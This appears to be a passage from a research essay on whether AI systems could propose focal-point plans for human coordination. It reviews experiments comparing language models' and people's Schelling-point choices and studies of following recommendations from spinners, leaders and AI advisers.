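Another reader, David Mathers, asked why we should be better at describing viatopia than utopia. MacAskill suggests an answer with his example of a teenager who may have no idea which career she wants but knows that a good education will be useful. Likewise, communities with very different goals can all see the value of peace and scientific knowledge. They are less likely to agree on who should make decisions, or on what counts as a better argument. The delegates at the Constitutional Convention left many questions open, but they had to agree on one constitution.

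That doesn't defeat the case for openness. Like the AI developers Torges describes, groups may find it easier to agree on a process before they know whom it will favour. An agreement that expires would lower the stakes further.

Whether it makes sense to wait depends on whether people can change their minds later. Suppose the payoffs in the valley are yearly. Each group gets 2 without a plan and 7 under S, so each group loses 5 by waiting a year. If the groups use that year to discover a plan worth 8 to each of them, they gain 1 a year over S from then on and take five years to recover the loss. If they could have started with S and switched later, they had no need to wait. Delay makes most sense for choices that people can't undo. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill similarly recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path.

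But people can't always divide a choice or postpone it. MacAskill asks whether humanity should speed up AI, to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow down and become wiser and better at coordinating first. One country can't choose the slower future for itself while another races ahead, because powerful AI built in one would affect both. They can't put off the decision either, because companies will keep building AI in the meantime. How much people need a common proposal depends on how many of their most important choices are like this one.

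## Whether people and AI systems find the same options salient

When a group needs a common proposal, it helps if the AI and the people notice the same options, because the AI could then name a plan that everyone half expected. If the option it finds obvious seems strange to people, the proposal can work only by being public, as the crown on Ana's head did.

### What makes an option stand out

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use a list of four features that can make an option stand out, which Sarit Kraus and two colleagues published in 2000:

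- Uniqueness: it is the only option with some property. In the valley, S is the only plan that gives all three groups the same.
- Uniqueness complement: it is the only option without a property that the others share. T is the only plan that isn't acceptable to everyone, so an option can stand out for a bad reason.
- Centrality: it is the midpoint of a symmetrical range, as 50 roughly is for the numbers from 1 to 100.
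- Extremeness: it is the largest or the smallest, like 1 or 100.

These features often point to different options, and the list doesn't show which one other people will prefer. Cultural meaning may determine the choice, as it did for the New England students who chose Grand Central Station. People also have to notice a feature before it can help them. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, only 1979 is prime, but most people would just see that 2000 looks different.

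A plan for a society has far more details than a number or a year. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, an online essay about policy on artificial general intelligence, argues that people can rally around a policy more easily if it has few details to adjust. Ideas change as people pass them on, both by accident and because people reshape them to suit themselves. If the idea is simple, listeners can work out what the original was. The essay's main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call for governments to halt research on smarter-than-human AI, which can be summarized as "Shut it all down". A ban on training models above a certain amount of computation is harder to rally around, because supporters can argue about the amount.

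One commenter thought that catchy ideas usually spread first and people later coordinate around them without much reflection. Neither the essay nor the commenter offers data, and both could be right. Workable plans are rarely simple, which is the more serious problem for an AI proposer. The American formula for allocating kidneys, for example, has ten variables. But people who can all look up the same text only have to remember which text it is.

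### Matching and differing on purpose

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. They adapted the experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden that compared free answers with attempts to give matching answers, and added a condition in which people tried to give different ones.

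Each person took part in one of three conditions. In the picking condition, any valid answer would do. In the coordination condition, people could earn a $1 bonus by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and in the divergence condition they could earn it by giving a different one. The models received similar instructions, without money, and answered each question 50 times in each condition. The table shows how often two respondents gave the same answer, averaged over the twelve questions.

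| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Most of their success at matching came from being alike, since copies of a model already agreed 58% of the time when picking with no reason to agree. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question will always match its copy, even without understanding the game, and will never differ from it when it needs to. Google's Gemma 3 27B came close to this, with copies that agreed 92% of the time when picking, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ.

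However, copies of 12 of the 16 models agreed more often when trying to match than when picking. The share of answers to the number question that were 1 rose from 5.8% when the models were picking to 78.8% when they were trying to match. The models also wrote much more then about what a partner would think of, or about which answer was the natural meeting point.

The table probably understates how much the models adjusted. The researchers told the models to think thoroughly in the coordination and divergence conditions but not in the picking condition. When they added this instruction to the picking condition, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available.

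The models could list close to 100 valid answers to most questions, so a lack of answers didn't cause their trouble giving different ones. When the researchers asked them to write such a list and then choose from it at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Copies agreed more in all three conditions at the lowest temperature, and less at the highest. But at both extremes, the models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

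Giving the models personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants brought agreement between copies of the same model closer to the human rates, though people were still better at differing. Personas made it harder for different models to match and didn't help them differ.

A group that asks ten copies of a model for new plans may get the same few ideas ten times. Asking for something unusual may not help much. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 44 models asked to name an unusual fruit chose durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

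### Whether they agree on the same answers

Models can match one another on an answer that few people would give. The next table lists the most common answers in the coordination condition of Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. The last column gives the share of people who chose the models' most common answer.

| Question | People's favourite | Models' favourite | People who gave the models' favourite |
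|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Michael Jordan 28% | LeBron James 37% | 21% |
| Car manufacturer | Ford 47% | Toyota 98% | 23% |
| City | New York 50% | Paris 53% | 23% |
| Colour | blue 60% | blue 82% | 60% |
| Disease | cancer 51% | influenza 33% | 5% |
| Flower | rose 84% | rose 95% | 84% |
| Food | pizza 43% | pizza 74% | 43% |
| Shape | square 49% | circle 63% | 23% |
| Letter | A 73% | E 50% | 6% |
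| Month | November 36% | January 51% | 29% |
| Positive number | 2 33% | 1 79% | 22% |
| Character trait | honesty 32% | honesty 57% | 32% |

People and models had the same favourite on only four of the twelve questions. Some of the differences are easy to explain. The people lived in the United States, where Ford and New York are natural choices. They answered on 24 November, which is probably why so many chose November. Among letters, E stands out because it is the most common in English text, and A because it comes first in the alphabet.

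Still, a random person and a random model would match about 30% of the time, almost as often as two people do, according to an estimate based on multiplying the shares of the most common answers. This is because the models concentrate on answers that many people also give. A model could do much better by learning what people expect. Always giving people's most common answer would match 49% of them on average, compared with 31% for the models' most common answer.

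This calculation is only a rough guide, because the people were trying to match other people, while the models were trying to match other models. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that their partner was "another person". Copies of the same model still agreed about as often when trying to match, but that doesn't show whether their answers moved closer to those people would give.

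Parikh found similar differences in a census of 105 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh asked for one-word answers without mentioning a partner. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, whereas only 31% of people named it first in an earlier study. For 14 categories, Parikh gave each model one vote and compared the results with people's first answers. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes but only 34% of the people's, and the two groups had the same top answer in just five categories.

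At least one person had also given 92% of the models' answers, but the models rarely gave the answers that were less common among people. For example, 14% of people named orange as their first fruit, while it accounted for only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

The groups differed most when naming countries. Two-thirds of the people named their own, the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. A model has no home country to use as a focal point. The people in Parikh's comparison were American students around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, so their age, nationality or task may explain some of the other differences.

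*Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a small informal test in which five models from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts. On average, a pair of models matched about 43% of the time. All five answered "a minor lake" with "pond", which the author didn't think was a natural response. The test didn't compare the models with people, so we don't know how many people would have answered "pond".

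### Why people did better in Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from a 2010 study by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues. The earlier study involved about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. Depending on their instructions, people picked an option, guessed what a partner had picked or tried to choose the same option as a partner.

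The researchers scored the answers with the coordination index, which is the chance that two respondents drawn at random chose the same option. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

CI = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose ten people choose among five times of the week. Six choose Saturday night, two choose Friday lunchtime, one chooses Monday morning and one chooses Sunday night. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and a second person. Both chose Saturday night in 6 × 5 = 30 of these, and Friday lunchtime in 2 × 1 = 2. The index is the share of draws in which the two choices match, which is 32/90, or about 0.36. To compare questions with different numbers of options, the researchers multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 1.78 here. On this normalised scale, random choices score 1 on average, and full agreement with five options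 scores 5.

When trying to match, people scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. The main analysis covers seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Taken together, these models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models did better with others from their own family; the Llama models, for example, scored 2.50 on the Nottingham questions.

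The biggest gaps were on three of the Nottingham questions. One offered the five times of the week from the example above, and people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night while the models split between two answers. On another, people chose to win money over champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, while the models most often chose chocolate. People scored 4.33 on that question and the models 2.71.

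The third question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. The researchers then advised the models to choose the option most different from the others. Almost all of them switched to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and their coordination index rose to 2.86, very close to the people's 2.88. But a person who chose Florida and a model that chose Ontario would both get nothing. The index measures only agreement within a group, so a high score doesn't show that the group would agree with another.

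### Why more reasoning didn't help

Two of the models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, have adjustable levels of reasoning. Aharon and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which wasn't a reliable way to coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the options.

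The same habit could lead the groups in the valley to back different plans. Suppose each group asks a copy of the same model which plan to back and follows its answer, and the model defaults to the first option listed. If all three groups list the plans in the same order, starting with P, they will all back P. If each group lists its own favourite first, they will back P, Q and R, and get 2 each.

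Reasoning can also produce too many clever answers. Given the list of years that includes 1979 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is prime, while people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly said 2000. When the researchers asked GPT-oss-120B to think like someone from Nottingham and set its reasoning level to high, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. The model's facts were correct, but it wrongly predicted which facts other people would use.

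That request was part of a "culture" prompt, which worked well on other questions. The prompt told the models that they were from Nottingham and that their partner was a person from Nottingham, and asked them to choose what they and their partner would like to do or have. On the question about times of the week, nearly all the models then chose Saturday night, for a score of 4.74. Across all the Nottingham questions, the prompt raised the Llama models' score from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen models' from 2.14 to 2.31. Because the prompt both mentioned culture and changed the supposed partner from a model to a person, we can't tell which change helped.

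Aharon and colleagues also ran GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. They present these results only as a supplement, because their main analysis relies on models whose full reasoning they could read. Their explanation of the Nottingham failures therefore rests on older, open models. Newer models may reason better about what people expect, but the census suggests they still have their own preferences.

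### When people and AI systems have to match each other

The most direct evidence comes from Aharon and colleagues, who combined people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's and compared the normalised index for the mixed group with the index for people alone. When the task was to match, adding the model lowered the Nottingham score by 0.87 from 2.18, most of the way down to chance. The score fell by 0.49 with the culture prompt and by 1.04 with the advice to choose the most distinctive option. That advice had helped the models agree with one another about Ontario, but it made the mixed group worse overall.

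The mixed group did better on the Amsterdam questions, where the score fell by 0.54 with the ordinary prompt but by less than 0.1 with any other prompt.

People and models also did well together in a game with a more visible rule. In the Bargaining Table, two players sit at different squares of a board with several discs on it. Without communicating, each decides which player should have each disc. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with those university students had made in an earlier study. Together, a student and the model earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students. If one of them had assigned every disc to the nearer player, the total would have been 66 or 76 points, depending on which one did so. People and models can both read distances off the board, whereas the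 appeal of Florida depends on what people know and like.

This also suggests that models can cope with some conflict of interest, since each player wanted the discs. But the students weren't playing against the AI, and they might have chosen differently if they had known about it.

People may be poor judges of what an AI will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made decisions about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then earned a bonus for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the participants' choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

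"Do whatever the AI would suggest" is a bad rule for people who haven't seen the suggestion, because each person may expect the AI to recommend the option they already prefer. They need to see the proposal itself and know that the others have seen it too.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a way to predict the outcomes of games between people and AI systems. They start from Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which nobody can gain on average by ignoring a recommendation. Since real players make mistakes, they relax this condition. In the notation used earlier for Aumann's condition, they require

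Σ_b *p(a, b)* × [*u(a, b)* − *u(a′, b)*] ≥ −*γₐ*

Here *γₐ* limits how much a player could gain by disobeying the recommendation *a*. There are usually many patterns of play that meet this condition, and the theory predicts the one closest to completely random play.

The researchers compared this theory with an older one that treats the players' choices as independent. The new theory fitted games between people much better, with an average error of 0.0040 instead of 0.0093, and fitted games between AI systems slightly better. The older theory fitted games between people and AI systems better, with an error about 11% lower.

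However, nobody played those human–AI games. The researchers constructed the results by multiplying the separate frequencies of people's and models' choices. If people had chosen "up" 60% of the time and a model had chosen "left" 50% of the time, they would record "up and left" 30% of the time. This makes the choices independent by construction, which favours the older theory. It also removes the connection between the players' choices that a focal point is supposed to add. The work offers a way to measure such a connection, but doesn't yet show whether an AI's proposal would create one.

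### How publicity can make up for an unnatural choice

A proposal can work even if it isn't what people would have thought of first. The shares in the table of favourites give an estimate of how much publicity such a proposal needs. Suppose you earn a prize for naming the same car manufacturer as a random partner. Without a proposal, 47% of people say Ford and 23% say Toyota. An AI then publicly proposes Toyota. Let *q* be the share of people who hear the proposal and follow it, and suppose everyone else answers as before. Your partner will say Toyota with probability *q* + 0.23(1 − *q*), and Ford with probability 0.47(1 − *q*). Toyota is the better choice if *q* is greater than 0.24/1.24, or about 19%.

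A less natural proposal needs more people to follow it. When people try to match on a letter, only 6% say E, while 73% say A. If an AI proposed E, following it would improve your chance of matching only if more than 40% of people followed it too. The same calculation gives a threshold of at most 50%, even for an option that nobody would have chosen otherwise. These thresholds apply to matching one random partner. In a game like Myerson's, one mismatch leaves everybody with nothing, so a few people who hadn't heard the proposal could make it fail.

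An AI has a lot of freedom in what it proposes if everyone will hear the proposal. If only some people will hear it, the AI should propose something people already lean towards. It would do better to ask a sample of people what they expect others to choose than to rely on its own sense of what is obvious.

These thresholds also apply only if nobody minds which letter or car manufacturer wins. People who would lose something by following the proposal need more confidence that others will follow it. If matching on E were worth half as much to you as matching on A, you would need to expect about 58% of people to follow the proposal, rather than 40%.

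## Whether people follow a proposal that favours someone else

Schelling thought that when traffic lights fail at a junction, drivers tend to obey a bystander who steps into the road and directs them. Each driver would rather go first, and the bystander can't punish anyone. But a driver who has seen the bystander wave the other car forward expects it to move, and would rather wait than crash.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argued that laws influence people partly in this way. If a smoker and a non-smoker both know about a smoking ban, they can tell which of them should give way, so the ban might change what they do even if nobody enforces it. McAdams didn't claim that this effect matters more than penalties. It works only if both people would rather give way than argue, so a smoker who would rather argue than put out the cigarette has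 no reason to obey an unenforced ban.

An AI that proposed one of several acceptable futures would rely on the same effect, because some people would have to accept a future that suited others better.

### When it pays to give way

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, studied this with a game known as Hawk/Dove or Chicken. Two players each choose whether to insist or yield. The table gives your payoff first and the other player's second, in dollars:

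| | Other player yields | Other player insists |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| You insist | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

In two of the equilibria, one player insists and the other yields, and each player prefers the one in which they insist. In a third, both players choose at random, with equal chances of insisting and yielding. Yielding then pays $1 or nothing, and insisting gains $2 or loses $1, with each outcome equally likely. Either choice averages 50 cents, so neither player can do better by changing.

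If two people let a public coin toss decide who insists, each gets $2 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $1. Both should welcome the toss beforehand. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing if both follow the toss, and may wonder whether to insist anyway.

Let *p* be the chance that the other player insists. Yielding pays 1 − *p* on average, and insisting pays 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*. Yielding is at least as good if

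1 − *p* ≥ 2 − 3*p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/2

So the loser should yield only if the winner is at least as likely to insist as to yield. By the same calculation, the winner should insist only if the loser is at least as likely to yield as to insist. When both play at random, each is equally likely to insist or yield, so each has a reason to follow the coin if they expect the other to be even slightly more likely to follow it than not.

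The theory doesn't guarantee that a coin toss will shift people's expectations. The winner might suspect that the loser will ignore the result, and the loser might count on that suspicion, so an experiment is needed to find out what people do.

### Following a spinner or a leader

McAdams and Nadler had 95 students play the game for real money. Each student played about nine rounds, each time with a new anonymous partner. Some groups played without guidance. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner at the start of each round, and it pointed to one of the two unequal equilibria. In the remaining groups, a fellow student acted as leader and wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. The leader had either won a random draw or scored well in a quiz about a recent election.

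The experimenters told the players they were free to ignore the recommendations. They also secretly told the leaders what to write, so that the leaders' recommendations followed the same sequence as the spinner's.

Without a message, players chose what the message would have recommended 51% of the time, about what chance would predict. They followed the spinner 65% of the time, the randomly chosen leader 74% and the leader chosen on merit 76%. All three kinds of message had a clear effect, and the spinner, which everyone could see was random, raised the rate by more than half as much as either leader did. Players followed the merit-based leader reliably more often than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of leader could easily be chance.

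A player who expected others to behave like this had good reason to yield. If 60% of those told to insist do so, someone told to yield averages 40 cents by yielding and 20 cents by insisting.

Even so, a message that most people follow can leave many conflicts unresolved. If both players choose at random, they both insist 25% of the time. If three-quarters of people obey whatever the message recommends, this falls only to about 19% (1/4 × 3/4), because both insist whenever the player it disfavours disobeys and the player it favours obeys. The average payoff rises only from 50 to 62.5 cents, well short of the dollar they could have had. If disfavoured players always yielded, the two players would never both insist, so a proposal's success depends mostly on whether the people it disfavours follow it.

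The players in the experiment probably avoided more clashes than this, because they were more willing to follow a recommendation to yield than one to insist. They also came to judge fairness by the messages. On a seven-point scale, they rated partners who followed the recommendation 5.30 for fairness and those who didn't 4.54. They considered yielding basically fair whatever the message, but thought insisting was fair only if the message had recommended it. The favoured side may come to feel entitled to what a proposal gives it, even if the proposal was arbitrary.

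Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's 2008 experiment seems to contradict this, since a ten-cent conflict over X and Y was enough to spoil coordination. But the messages still helped in Hawk/Dove, where the conflict is much larger because one player gets $2 and the other nothing.

One likely reason is that nobody had proposed X. Players had to decide whether their partner would follow the label or the payoffs, whereas McAdams and Nadler's players had all watched somebody point to an outcome. But the experiments used different games, so comparing them can't show how unequal the payoffs can be before people stop following an explicit proposal.

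### How unequal a proposal can be

Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested whether people follow a proposal that favours someone else, with 288 people in Istanbul. Two players each chose A or B. They got nothing if they chose the same letter; otherwise, the player who chose A got the larger share of a prize and the other got the smaller share. A computer recommended A to one player and B to the other at random, and both players knew this.

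The researchers varied the shares. The second column below shows how confident a player must be that the other will take the larger share for accepting the smaller one to be worthwhile. If the larger share is *M*, the smaller is *n*, and the other player chooses A with probability *q*, then choosing B pays *qn* on average and choosing A pays (1 − *q*)*M*. B is therefore at least as good as A if *q* ≥ *M*/(*M* + *n*).

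| Larger and smaller share | Confidence needed to accept the smaller share | Accepted the smaller share when told to | Took the larger share when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 59% | 84% | 92% |
| 13 and 7 | 65% | 79% | 87% |
| 10 and 4 | 71% | 67% | 94% |
| 7 and 1 | 88% | 58% | 91% |
| 10 and 1 | 91% | 47% | 87% |
| 13 and 1 | 93% | 41% | 92% |

People told to take the larger share nearly always did. Most of those told to take the smaller share agreed when it was 7, but more than half refused when it was 1 and their partner would get 10 or 13.

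Anbarcı and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of being worse off than others. Suppose each unit by which your partner is ahead feels like losing α units of your own. If your partner goes for the larger share *M*, accepting the smaller share *n* is worth *n* − α(*M* − *n*) to you, while refusing leaves you both with nothing. Accepting is no worse than refusing only if α is at most *n*/(*M* − *n*). That limit is 7/3 when the shares are 10 and 7, but only 1/12 when they are 13 and 1, so someone who minds inequality even slightly would refuse the second split.

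Selfish players could also have refused the most unequal shares, because refusing paid more on average. When the shares were 13 and 1, about 8% of the favoured players failed to take the larger share, so accepting the smaller share paid 0.92 on average and trying for the larger one paid 1.08. When the shares were 10 and 1, accepting the smaller share paid 0.87 and trying for the larger one paid 1.30.

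But refusing was a bad gamble when the shares were 7 and 1. It paid 0.62, while accepting paid 0.91, and 42% of people still refused. A third refused even when the shares were 10 and 4 and accepting paid several times as much as refusing. Some of them may have misjudged their partners, but self-interest and accurate expectations can't explain all the refusals.

Doubts about whether other people will follow a recommendation matter too. After a round in which following the recommendations had worked, or would have worked, people were up to about 30 percentage points more likely to accept the smaller share. Anbarcı and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment by Cason and Sharma, in which people followed recommendations more often when they played against computers that always followed theirs.

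In some rounds, one player in each pair could decide whether the computer would make recommendations to both of them. Players asked for recommendations 78% of the time, and about as often when the shares were very unequal. Yet when the shares were 13 and 1, the players offered the smaller share then accepted it only 47% of the time. Groups might similarly agree to let an AI choose a plan and then refuse to back it.

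The valley gives a rough idea of what this could mean for a larger group. Compared with having no plan, P gives A a gain of 7 and B and C gains of 4 each, which is about as unequal as shares of 13 and 7. Suppose an AI proposes P and the groups respond independently, at the rates in that row of the table. B and C would each back P 79% of the time and A would back it 87% of the time, so all three would back it about 54% of the time. That is far better than the 1 in 16 chance of agreeing if they picked at random, but it still leaves them without a plan nearly half the time. B and C would have to concede less if the AI proposed S instead.

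### Telling everyone, or telling each person separately

Aumann showed that a mediator can sometimes help by telling players only their own part of a recommendation. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared private recommendations with public ones by having 96 people play another version of Chicken. Each player got 2 points if both insisted and 14 if both yielded. If only one insisted, that player got 17 and the other got 11.

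Under the public system, a computer chose at random which player should insist, so each player also knew the other's instruction. The private system worked like Aumann's mediator, so someone told to yield couldn't tell what the other player had been told. Players who always obeyed would average 14 points under either system.

| Recommendation | Average cost of disobeying if the other player obeys | How often players obeyed |
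|---|---|---|
| Public, yield | 9 | 88% |
| Public, insist | 3 | 69% |
| Private, yield | 3 | 75% |
| Private, insist | 3 | 65% |

Whether a recommendation was public mattered most to people told to yield. Someone publicly told to yield knows that the other player has been told to insist, and that disobeying will probably mean getting 2 points instead of 11. Someone privately told to yield has an even chance of meeting a player who will also yield, so insisting is a better gamble. Overall, players obeyed public recommendations 78% of the time and private ones 72%, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

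About a third of the players told to insist yielded instead. Bone and colleagues suggest that some of them wanted the equal outcome, which gave both players 14 points. Players in Anbarcı and colleagues' study had less reason to be generous, because they got nothing if both chose the smaller share. An AI that favours one group may therefore meet some resistance even from that group, if its members see a fairer plan they would be happy with.

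### Neutral and interested advisers

People may also care whether the adviser has something to gain. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, asked pairs of students to choose among three options. Each student got 6 points if both chose the first option, 5 if both chose the second, 4 if both chose the third, and nothing if their choices differed. Each point was worth 50 cents.

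Without advice, all 20 players chose the first option. When the experimenter advised them to choose the second, 9 out of 18 did so, even though it was worse for both of them. Following the advice can be sensible, because the second option is better for you if you think your partner is more than 6/11 (about 55%) likely to follow it too.

The researchers then added a passive third person, who got 5 points if the pair matched on the second option and nothing otherwise. They compared the choices of pairs who received no advice, advice from that person, or advice from a student who had nothing to gain:

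| Source of the advice | Chose the second option | Pairs that matched on it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 61% | 33% |
| The person who would gain from it | 63% | 31% |
| A neutral student | 81% | 75% |

Many players were willing to give up a point to help the third person, but being asked by that person made almost no difference. The same request from a neutral student was much more effective. Each advice condition had only 32 players, however, and the difference between 63% and 81% only just met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. The two players also had the same interests, so the experiment didn't test whether one would give way to the other.

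An AI would have the advantage of a neutral adviser only if people believed that neither the AI nor its developer stood to gain from the proposal. People might also react differently to advice from an AI than to advice from a student or a spinner.

### AI as an adviser

An experiment at the University of Bologna comes close to testing a public proposal written by an AI. Bigoni and Paoli (2023) preregistered the design in *Coordination and Leadership*. Each member of a five-person group chooses an effort level from 0 to 3. Effort is costly, and the lowest level chosen determines what the group achieves. One person, who has played before, leads the group and writes a message urging everyone to choose 3. The leader then sees a message ChatGPT wrote for the same purpose and decides which one to send. The others know whether the leader or ChatGPT wrote the message they receive.

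Bigoni and Paoli set out to test whether people would choose less effort after a message from ChatGPT, and whether they would expect less from one another. They have finished collecting the data, but the public registry lists no results. The results will be hard to interpret if leaders who prefer ChatGPT's message differ from those who prefer their own, or if followers think they do. Everyone in this game would like the whole group to choose 3, so the experiment can't show whether people will follow an AI that asks them to accept less than somebody else gets.

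*Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) studied advice from a simple algorithm in two pricing and production games where people compete with one another. In the first, three players set prices between 10 and 100. The player with the lowest price earned that price, and the others earned nothing. Since everyone had a reason to undercut the others, the only equilibrium was for all three to charge 10. Advice to charge more raised prices at first, but they gradually fell towards 10, as one would expect when advice doesn't point to an equilibrium.

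In the second game, players chose how much to produce. The algorithm advised some of them to produce less than was individually most profitable, which would keep prices high if they all complied. These players continued to produce less than the equilibrium amount and made larger profits. So advice can sometimes have a lasting effect even if people could gain by departing from it. It can also hurt people who have no say, such as the customers who would pay the higher prices in real markets of this kind.

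In both games, players responded more to personal advice than to advice that everyone shared. If the advice had worked as a focal point, shared advice would probably have had the larger effect, because it gives people a better idea of what others will do. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that people may feel more ownership of personal advice. But each game had only one equilibrium, so there was nothing for a focal point to select.

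Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied private advice in a game with more room for mutual benefit. Three people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They took turns proposing a swap, which the other two could accept or decline. In one version, an AI adviser based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested each move, which the player could use, change or ignore.

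Groups with access to the adviser did no better than groups in an earlier experiment that played without AI. The suggestions seem to have been good. In the adviser games, accepted trades that began with AI help created an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that people proposed unaided. But people often changed or rejected the AI's suggestions, and the researchers think this made trades more like the cautious, equal-looking swaps that people make without help. Time pressure may have contributed, because players had only 60 seconds for a turn and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond.

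People could undo a common proposal by editing it in private. If an AI proposed P and each group in the valley made a small change in its own favour, the groups would no longer back the same plan.

Neither these three experiments nor the studies below of AI systems as delegates or players tested whether people who prefer different equilibria would follow one public recommendation from an AI. McAdams and Nadler's experiment could test this with one more condition, in which the recommendation on the blackboard came from an AI. Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence that people would follow an AI's recommendation is that they follow recommendations from students and spinners.

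### AI as a delegate

An AI can also act for one of the parties. In another version of Zhu and colleagues' trading game, players could let the AI make a move for them but could not change or veto it. Groups with this option achieved an estimated 8 percentage points more of the possible gains from trade than the earlier groups without AI, which had achieved 54%. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of assistance.

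Few players wanted to give up that much control. When asked what kind of help they would choose for another game, 19% picked the delegate, 44% picked the adviser, and 15% picked a coach that commented on their own ideas, while 21% wanted no AI.

Zhu and colleagues hid from players whether their partners were using AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people behave differently when they know. In five two-player games, ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one of the players, who still received the resulting payoff. The other player said what they would do if they faced the person and what they would do if they faced ChatGPT:

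| | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Made the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Trusted the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated when doing so paid only if both did | 76% | 70% |

The first row is the most relevant to focal points. People became less predictable when they had to match an AI's choice, perhaps because they were less sure what it would be. Adapting ChatGPT to the preferences of the person it represented didn't restore the lost payoffs.

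When players couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was involved, they behaved much as they did with people, even though they expected others to use it. But *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) found that the mere possibility of AI use can make people more cautious. Participants in groups of four each divided 20 hours between a private project and a shared one. Each hour on the private project earned that person one coin. The shared project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour put in by whoever contributed least.

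If all four contribute 20 hours, each earns 32 coins. If one contributes only 10, the other three get 16 each, less than the 20 they could have had by keeping all their time for themselves. Everyone would like the whole group to contribute fully, but each person needs to be confident that all the others will.

People who could not use AI contributed an average of 12.62 hours when nobody else could use it either, and 10.4 when some of the others might be using it. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected the opposite, because an AI could have explained to its users why everyone should contribute more. People were about as willing to match the contributions of others in both cases, but they expected others to contribute less when some might be using AI. In a game about paying for a public good, the average contribution also fell, from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens out of 20.

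The unequal access may explain why these results differ from Dvorak and colleagues'. People who can't use AI might feel at a disadvantage against those who can. A public proposal would avoid that problem by giving everyone the same advice, though some groups might still ask a private AI how to respond to it.

### AI as a fellow player

People may work together less well when an AI joins them as a teammate. *Super Mario Meets AI* describes an experiment in which some teams played a Nintendo Switch game with an automated teammate. The AI was better at the game than people, but teams that included it performed worse and more often failed to coordinate. Their human members also trusted the team less and put in less effort. The effects were largest in the short term and among teams with low or medium skill, so practice might reduce them.

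Automated teammates may play differently from people, which makes it hard to separate reactions to AI from reactions to an unfamiliar style of play. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided this problem by labelling some human players as AI. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two members could make a deal without the third. Players saw whether each opponent was labelled as a human or an AI, but didn't know their own label.

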